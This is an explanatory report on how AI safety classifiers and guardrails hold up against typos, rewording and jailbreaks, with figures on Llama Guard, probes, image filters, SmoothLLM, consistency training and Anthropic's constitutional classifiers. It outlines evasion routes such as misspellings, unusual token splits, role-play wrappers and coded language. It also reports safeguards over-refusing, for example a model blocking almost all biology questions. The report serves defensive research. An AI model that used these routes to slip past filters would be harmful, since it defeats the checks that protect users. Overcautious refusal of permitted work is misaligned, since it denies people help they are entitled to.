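|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
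| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The confidently safe replies fit the threshold explanation well, since fewer than 1% of them changed verdict. The middle group changed most often in four of the six models. The confidently unsafe replies don't fit the explanation, because 36% to 75% of them changed verdict even though their scores were far from 0.5.

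Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a language model that rephrases an offensive remark may soften it, and the check that the meaning stayed the same was weak. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the checking model was right only 64% of the time when it accepted two sentences as equivalent. A more cautious setting was right 92% of the time but found only 6.5% of the true matches. The unsafe groups may also be tiny, since 75% and 60% could be three replies out of four and three out of five.

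Other evidence confirms that classifiers can be wrong far from the threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted wrong verdicts made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models in its comparison, made substantially more of these errors than another classifier, LLaDA-Guard.

Text around a request can also change the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers surrounded users' prompts with retrieved documents, as a search-based chatbot does. The documents changed between 3% and 24% of verdicts, depending on the guardrail, and on average 72% of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. Adding documents alters the input much more than a typo or a comma does, so these rates don't measure the effect of such small edits.

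### When the filter and the generator differ

An edit like the misspelled "ottter" can make a filter miss a request that the generator still interprets correctly. This can also happen with a trained classifier, because it is often a different model from the generator.

For example, Meta built the filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 on Microsoft's small mDeBERTa model, not on Llama, according to the model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. The core of the filter has 86 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models it can protect, has 8 billion. The filter also has its own tokenizer and training data, and it handles at most 512 tokens at a time.

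The tokenizer alone can greatly affect how well a model handles altered text. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and gave them the same altered questions. Typos and similar noise in English reduced accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the tokenizer. Decorative Unicode lettering reduced it by 11% with a tokenizer that normalises such characters, and by 51% to 61% with the other 13. The study used ordinary questions and no filter, but a filter and a generator with different tokenizers could also differ in how well they handle an altered harmful request.

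Differences in training also matter, and chat models handle broken-up text surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models prompts split into random, unusual tokens. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Qwen kept 90.8% even when every character was a separate token.

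Before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, these models often produced gibberish from oddly split prompts, though some of it showed that the model had partly understood the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat such text as misspelled, and that they imitate the supposed mistakes until they are trained to answer instead.

A small filter trained on neatly written examples may lack this ability. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues in which unusual token splits kept a prompt's meaning but got it past guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Ordinary users can change the text but can't directly choose how it is split, so these tests show that the mismatch exists but don't measure how often a typo exposes it. Meta modified the tokenizer in Prompt Guard 2 to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens.

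### Typos that mislead a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations instead of the text. Both work from the same tokens, which seems to avoid this mismatch. But *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that ordinary typos can mislead a probe even when the generator still interprets the request correctly.

They first measured how far a typo moves the activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In 100 prompts, they replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. At the altered token, the model's activation vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the effect had mostly fallen below 15% of its original size.

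Many probes read only the vector at the end of the user's message, so edits near the end matter most. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end turned that vector by 4.7 degrees. Changing the final question mark to a full stop turned it by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash turned it by 26.4. The vectors for two different prompts are 34.6 degrees apart on average, so changing one character at the end can move the vector about three quarters as far as switching to a different prompt does.

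The researchers tested probes only on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 168,440 messages from 29 collections to train and test a probe that separates harmless messages from harmful ones, such as jailbreaks and scams. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, including typos, a misplaced capital and changes to the final punctuation. Each edit is an ordinary mistake, but the combination is a stress test that isn't based on measurements of how people type.

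| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Harmful messages caught, unaltered | Harmful messages caught, with typos |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At the 1% setting, the share of harmful messages that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, more than a fivefold increase.

The typos barely changed most scores, but one harmful message in twenty lost at least 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 1, far more than the slight shift in the threshold example. One harmless message in twenty gained at least 0.185. The researchers reset the threshold for the altered messages to keep false positives at 1%, so part of the drop in detection probably comes from harmless messages whose typos made them look suspicious.

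To check whether the typos changed the models' own behaviour, David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of responses from the three models. About half the prompts were harmful. In 94.6% of the pairs, the responding model had interpreted the altered prompt as the same request. The response stayed substantively the same in 76.6% of all pairs. With the edits from the probe test, this share was 82% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With typos in every second word, it fell to between 50% and 76%.

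The claim that responses stay the same therefore holds fairly well for ordinary typos but not for heavy ones. It is weakest for Llama, the only model with probe results, because 18% of its responses changed even with ordinary typos. But Llama recognised the same request in at least 98% of those pairs, and the probe is supposed to classify the request rather than the response.

Heavy typos also affected refusals. Across both levels of typos, the models changed their decision on 27 of 294 harmful pairs. Of these changes, 15 were towards complying, mostly under heavy typos, and 12 were towards refusing.

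The most effective fix for the single-vector probe was to have it read a vector later in the text. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reads the vector at the end of it, where the effect of a typo has largely faded. It then removes the added text before the model replies. Detection with typos rose to 98.7%, 0.6 points below the result for unaltered messages with the same added text, whereas training on altered text left a loss of 3.7 points. The extra work took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

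Ordinary edits lowered the scores of probes that read the whole message by at most 0.5 points. Under heavy typos, one of these probes, which weighted every token equally, lost 16.8 points, while two that gave more weight to the most informative tokens each lost just under 4.

These results come from messages like those in the training data. Unfamiliar messages were a much bigger problem for the probe than misspelled ones. The researchers also tested it on collections left out of training, seven of which contained both harmful and harmless messages. Without typos, the original probe caught only 38.9% of the harmful messages in those seven at 1% false positives. Typos lowered that by 3.5 points. The probe with the added text caught 47.2% and lost 4.5 points to typos, so the repair no longer reduced the loss from typos.

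### Comparing a prompt with listed concepts

Some image generators use a filter that is partway between a word list and a trained classifier. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. The filter compares the prompt's embedding, often from CLIP, with stored embeddings of unsafe concepts, and blocks the prompt if its cosine similarity to any of them passes a threshold. Stable Diffusion's image filter works similarly but checks the picture instead of the prompt.

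On the children's website that bans wine, such a filter could catch "a glass of fermented grape juice", because its embedding should be close to that of "wine". But the filter compares the prompt with only one concept at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the prompt has a similarity of 0.62. Rewording that lowers the similarity to 0.59 gets the prompt through, even if it is still much closer to drinking than to anything harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would catch the reworded prompt, but might also block a request for a picture of a fruit stall. And since the filter either blocks or allows each prompt, a user can keep rewording until one version passes.

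Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the prompt with sets of harmful and harmless examples. A small network first adjusts CLIP's embeddings so that the two kinds lie further apart. The system then finds the 11 nearest examples of each kind, and a second network turns the prompt's similarities to them into a score. Using only the nearest example proved unreliable. For one harmless prompt about licking hair, the nearest concept was sexual because of the word "licking", but the system classified the prompt as harmless when it compared it with the larger sets. With 20 or more neighbours, the system started to include concepts that had little to do with the prompt.

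If the system flags a prompt, it generates the picture but does not show it to the user yet. It disturbs one patch of the picture at a time and measures how much this reduces the similarity to the harmful concepts. It then blurs the patches that reduced the similarity most and returns the rest unchanged. This gives the user less information about the filter's limits than a refusal would, although a blurred patch still shows that the filter reacted.

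The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, with four sets of sexual prompts. Two of the sets came from a program that rewrites prompts to evade filters. With the protection, an automatic detector found 96.7% to 99.7% less nudity than without it. The reduction was 71% to 75% with Stable Diffusion's standard image filter and 93% to 99% with SafeGen, the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

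The same paper also reports less impressive results. At the threshold the researchers chose, 14% to 20% of the prompts still led to pictures that the standard image filter classified as harmful. The system had flagged 94% to 99% of the prompts, so most of these failures must have happened after detection, when the blurring missed something or did too little. Both sets of results could be right, because one counts exposed body parts and the other counts prompts, and the standard filter also makes mistakes.

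Two further figures are harder to reconcile. For one set of prompts, the system removed 99.5% of the nudity in the main results but 92.8% in a test of its components. In the same test, blocking every flagged prompt outright removed only 74.5% of the nudity, which makes little sense if the system flags about 99% of such prompts. The evidence suggests that the method improves on the standard filter, but the near-perfect figures need independent replication.

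For harmless prompts, the pictures matched the text almost as well as before, with an average CLIPScore of 24.45 compared with 24.56. The paper does not give the share of harmless prompts that the system flagged, and an average over 25,000 captions could change little even if the system blurred many pictures unnecessarily.

### The cost of blocking more

Developers can catch more altered prompts by lowering the threshold, which makes the filter stricter. But harmless prompts are so much more common than harmful ones that even a low rate of false positives affects many users. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a million prompts is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones blocks 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked prompts are harmful. In general:

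share of blocked prompts that are harmful = h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of all prompts that are harmful, c is the share of harmful prompts the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless prompts it flags.

The result depends heavily on h. If 1 prompt in 10 were harmful, 91% of the prompts the same filter blocked would be harmful. In the data for *Latent Undertow*, where 32% of the messages are harmful, the share would be 98%. A filter can therefore seem very precise on a test set even though most of the prompts it blocks in ordinary use are harmless.

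The table uses the probe results from David and colleagues to calculate what a stricter filter gains. It assumes a million messages with typos like those in their study, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful messages caught | 85.4% | 96.7% |
| Harmful messages blocked | 854 | 967 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
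| Share of blocked messages that are harmful | 7.9% | 1.9% |

Lowering the threshold recovers nearly all the detection lost to the typos. The classifier then catches 113 more harmful messages but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 350 for each additional harmful message caught.

This gives developers a strong reason to keep the threshold high. A high threshold is closer to the scores of harmful prompts, so a smaller drop in score lets one through.

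Classifiers that are good at ranking prompts can still fail at such a threshold. The first version of Prompt Guard scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one 98.7% of the time, but it caught only 21.2% of harmful prompts when Meta limited false positives to 1%. A small group of harmless prompts with very high scores can cause this, because the threshold has to be above the scores of nearly all harmless prompts. The second version caught 97.5%, which Meta attributes to a new training method.

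*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar collapse in some other detectors. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case in a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

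A first filter can send what it flags to a second model instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower safety model examines, because running that model on everything would take too much time and computing power. The first filter can then have a lower threshold, since a false positive uses some extra computation instead of blocking a prompt. With the probe's 5% setting, the slower model would check about 51,000 of the million messages, but not the 33 harmful ones that the probe missed.

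## What makes guardrails hold when the wording changes?

Developers can act on a prompt's text before the model processes it, on the model's training, or on the finished output. Defences that act on the prompt or the training are meant to make the system treat different wordings of the same request alike. A check on the output is largely unaffected by changes in wording because it examines the result instead of the prompt.

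### Text encoders that tolerate typos

Normalisation can undo changes to capitals and spacing, but it can't repair most typos. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a way of retraining CLIP's text encoder so that a misspelled caption gets nearly the same embedding as the correct one. For each training caption, a program looks for a damaging one-character edit. It tries 50 random positions, keeps the one that matters most, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training reduces this quantity:

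loss = (distance between the new encoder's embedding of the altered caption and the old encoder's embedding of the original)²

Since the old encoder supplies the training target, the new one fits into an existing image generator without changes to the other parts. The researchers excluded edits that produce a new English word, so the encoder did not learn to treat "ball" and "bell" as the same. Without this exclusion, it became much worse at matching pictures with their labels.

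Retraining the text encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.5 made it better at sorting news stories by topic when one character in each story had been changed. A program chose the most damaging edit it could find for each story, and retraining raised accuracy on the edited stories from 44.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy on unaltered stories fell by half a percentage point, and accuracy at labelling pictures fell by three points. In SDXL, pictures made from altered captions matched the original captions better after retraining. The method covers only character edits, so it doesn't protect against a changed word.

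The filter needs a sturdier encoder at least as much as the generator does. If only the generator gets one, a misspelled request that slips past the filter will produce a more faithful picture than before. The researchers note that CLIP models also filter explicit content, but they tested searches for ordinary pictures as a stand-in for filtering. With two characters changed, the sturdier encoder ranked the right picture first for 40% of queries instead of 31%.

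### Adding noise after the text encoder

In *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025) left the text encoder unchanged and trained the part of the generator that removes noise from the image. During training, they replaced some of the prompt's token embeddings with zeros or multiplied them by random numbers, so the generator had to learn to draw the right image from the altered embeddings.

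They used DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a particular subject, such as one person's dog, from a few photographs. To check quality, they measured how far the new pictures were from the training photographs for 11 subjects, using two generators and two kinds of damage. The altered training brought the pictures closer to the photographs in only 23 of the 44 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

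A second test used prompts that GPT-4o had altered to cause trouble. The paper's description of the results says the modified training did better in 65% of cases on average for Stable Diffusion 3, but the table is labelled "lower is better", which would make 65% a bad result. The label is probably a mistake. Even if it is, the gain is modest, and the paper's conclusion that the method "significantly" improves robustness is stronger than these figures support.

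### Correcting a text model's bias towards an answer

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared four ways of making text models less sensitive to a prompt's format, such as the capitals and punctuation in its labels. They used 52 tasks and eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

The most successful method, Batch Calibration, corrects a model's tendency to favour one answer whatever the question. It compares each option's probability with that option's average over a batch of questions:

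calibrated score = log(probability of the option) − average log(probability of that option) over the batch

If a format makes the model lean towards "yes", then "yes" gets a high average score, which lowers its final score. This correction raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly reduced the spread between formats in six, with almost no extra computing.

Batch Calibration works best when the correct answers are fairly evenly divided. When the researchers made one answer correct 90% of the time, the method's average ranking fell below that of the ordinary prompt. The split between harmful and harmless prompts is far more uneven than that. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the correction would probably push many harmless ones towards a "harmful" verdict.

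Another method was to train the models on the same examples in many formats. It produced the highest accuracy but reduced the spread in only one model. When the training examples came from a different collection, accuracy was lower than with the ordinary prompt. A third method, which penalizes answers that change when random tokens are replaced, ranked last with both balanced and unbalanced data.

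### Voting over several versions

The fourth method puts the same question in several formats and averages the probabilities. It reduced the spread in four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can drag down the average. Taking a majority vote avoids this. In a smaller test with ten tasks, voting reduced GPT-4.1's average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8, with almost no change in accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues did not repeat this test with unbalanced data. The model has to answer every version of the question, so the computation grows with the number of formats.

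SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks that Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's replies. If most of them are refusals, the user gets a refusal. It mainly targeted jailbreaks that add a string of near-gibberish, found by a computer search, to a harmful request. Changing a few characters often stops such a string from working, but the model can still interpret the request and refuse it. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of these attacks to below 1% on several models.

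The benefit of voting depends on how often the random edits break the jailbreak. Suppose the system votes across nine edited copies of the prompt and their results are independent. If each copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of a harmful majority is 2%. If each has a 60% chance, voting raises the risk to 73%. A jailbreak written in ordinary language may survive typos as easily as an honest request does, so voting offers much less protection against it. Running nine copies also takes about nine times the computing, and the added typos can spoil answers to harmless questions.

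### Training a model to respond alike

A model may refuse a plain request but comply when a user wraps it in a role-playing story. To correct this, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), recorded a model's refusal of the plain prompt and trained it to give the same reply to the wrapped one. Because the replies come from the model itself, developers don't have to write example answers, and the training data reflects the current model's rules.

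A second version trains the internal activations instead of the reply:

penalty = average of (activation with the wrapped prompt − original activation with the plain prompt)²

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and reasoning may reduce the effect of wording.

| | Before training | Trained on replies | Trained on activations |
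|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Training on replies stopped most of the jailbreaks, but it made the model refuse 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. These prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the increase would be smaller in ordinary use. The trade-off was milder in Gemma 3 27B, where the jailbreak rate on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% while the share of XSTest prompts answered stayed at 93.0%. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 prompts, and in a deliberately difficult sample, the researchers agreed with just 79% of the automatic judge's verdicts about refusals of harmless prompts.

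Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless prompts to training would reduce the wrongful refusals, but they didn't try it. The method also can't teach a model to refuse a request it already accepts when it is worded plainly. Training on those cases would make the model consistently unsafe, so they left them out.

Their tests added whole passages of text but did not vary letter case or punctuation. They also included some types of jailbreak used in the model's training. A newer study, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), gives reason to doubt that such training carries over to unfamiliar cases. The researchers trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task. Even with the best methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings was 40% to 57% of performance.

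One method penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities when the wording changes. In both Llama models, it brought the outputs closer together than any other method on familiar kinds of task, but this advantage disappeared on new kinds. Training on varied wordings, with a single wording in each batch, usually worked as well or better. In Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score for the worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. Mixing all the wordings of an example in one batch worked less well, apparently because the different wordings pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in opposite directions.

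The two studies are compatible. Refusing is one kind of decision, and a model can learn to stick to it despite certain distractions. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested the harder skill of handling new wordings of new tasks, and their models were much smaller than Gemini. Developers therefore have good evidence that consistency training works against familiar kinds of wrapper, but less reason to expect it to work against kinds left out of the training.

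### Checking what comes out

A check that examines only the finished picture doesn't use the prompt, so a typo can affect its result only by changing the picture. If "otter" and "ottter" produce the same picture, the check gives the same result for both.

A check on the generated picture also misses some unsafe pictures, and its decisions depend on where its threshold is set. A user who tries again gets a different picture, which may pass. The system also has to generate a picture before it can reject it. Some systems, such as Disciplined Diffusion, blur part of the picture instead of rejecting it.

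A text reply can also be harmless by itself but harmful in context. For example, if a user and a model agree to call wine "paint", a filter that examines only the reply would treat advice about storing wine as advice about storing paint. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people testing Anthropic's safeguards had used such coded language to get past a classifier that examined only replies.

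### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A constitutional classifier is trained on examples that a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a set of rules about what is allowed. Anthropic uses these classifiers mainly to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that it required 23.7% more computation and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

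To catch coded replies, Cunningham and colleagues introduced an "exchange classifier", which assesses the reply together with the prompt. This made the system harder to fool but used more compute. They then added a smaller classifier to screen exchanges first, and later replaced it with a probe. The probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores.

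| System | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers could use any wording, so the results cover far more than small edits, but they don't measure the effect of a typo or a comma.

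The clearest result is the saving in computing, as the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The drop in jailbreak rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final system, but expert testers outside the main programme found some against the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

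Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. Different traffic, training data or thresholds may explain the rest of the drop. Anthropic says the 0.05% applies to "harmless queries", but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful ones was probably lower.

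These figures come from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kind of safeguard can be far more intrusive under stricter rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a more capable model, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, which reduced these handovers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

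Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that a later update could reduce interventions over cybersecurity by roughly 60% per session for some users. One company's founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. The percentages don't show whether reducing interventions lets more harmful requests through.

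### Removing graphic material from the training data

The defences described so far leave the model able to produce what they are meant to stop. Developers can also remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. If a generator never learns to draw something, no change in wording should make it draw it.

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. In *MACE* (2024), Shilin Lu and colleagues compared version 2.1 with the older version 1.4, using the same set of risky prompts. An automatic detector found 743 exposed body parts in version 1.4's pictures and 586 in version 2.1's, a drop of 21%. The count includes feet and bellies, so it overstates how explicit the pictures were. The comparison may also understate what strict filtering can do, because Stability AI had loosened the filter for version 2.1. The two versions also use different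 text encoders, so the change in training data may not explain the whole drop.

The main objection is that generators can combine things they have learned separately. In 2021, OpenAI's first DALL·E drew armchairs in the shape of avocados, although such pictures must have been very rare in its training data. A model that has learned people, weapons and red liquids from harmless pictures may likewise be able to combine them into a violent scene. The objection is strongest for scenes made of common parts and weaker where the harm depends on details that harmless pictures don't contain.

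People with access to the model's parameters can also put the missing material back. DreamBooth can train a generator to depict a new subject from only three to five photographs. Filtering removes harmless pictures too. While developing DALL·E 2, OpenAI found that filtering out sexual pictures had removed a disproportionate share of the pictures of women.

### What several layers catch together

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first:

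share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% get past both, as many as with one check.

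OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 make it possible to calculate how much the errors of a prompt check and an image check overlap. Each figure in the table is a share of the images that broke the rules.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the prompt check | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by the image check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
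| Missed by both, actual | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed by both, if errors overlapped completely | 12.7% | 23.1% |

The actual figures are close to what independent errors would produce, even though both checks use the same safety model. This is probably because one check examines text and the other examines a picture. Two text filters with similar training would probably share more errors, since a typo that misleads one could easily mislead the other.

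Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that the scores of their probe and their external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped substantially more jailbreaks than either did alone, whereas combining two classifiers brought only a modest gain. The final system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, then converts the combined score to a probability. If a typo lowers the classifier's score by 2 and leaves the probe's unchanged, the combined score falls by only 0.9.

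The probe should also be fairly resistant to typos. Like the whole-message probes that David and colleagues tested, it draws on many tokens, so one odd token has limited influence.

Layered systems also differ in whether a single check can block a request. Suppose one check catches 95% of harmful requests and another catches 90%, each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent.

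| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 99.5% | 1.99% |
| Both checks must agree | 85.5% | 0.01% |

If either check can block an exchange, independent errors help catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones, because each check adds its own false positives. Anthropic's system is closer to requiring both checks to agree, since the larger classifier examines only what the probe sends it. The probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused roughly one in 110 of those exchanges.

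These calculations assume a fixed set of requests. Someone who keeps changing a prompt is looking for a wording that gets past every layer, as Mindgard's altered prompt did with ChatGPT. Independent errors make such wordings rarer, but people can still find one and reuse it.
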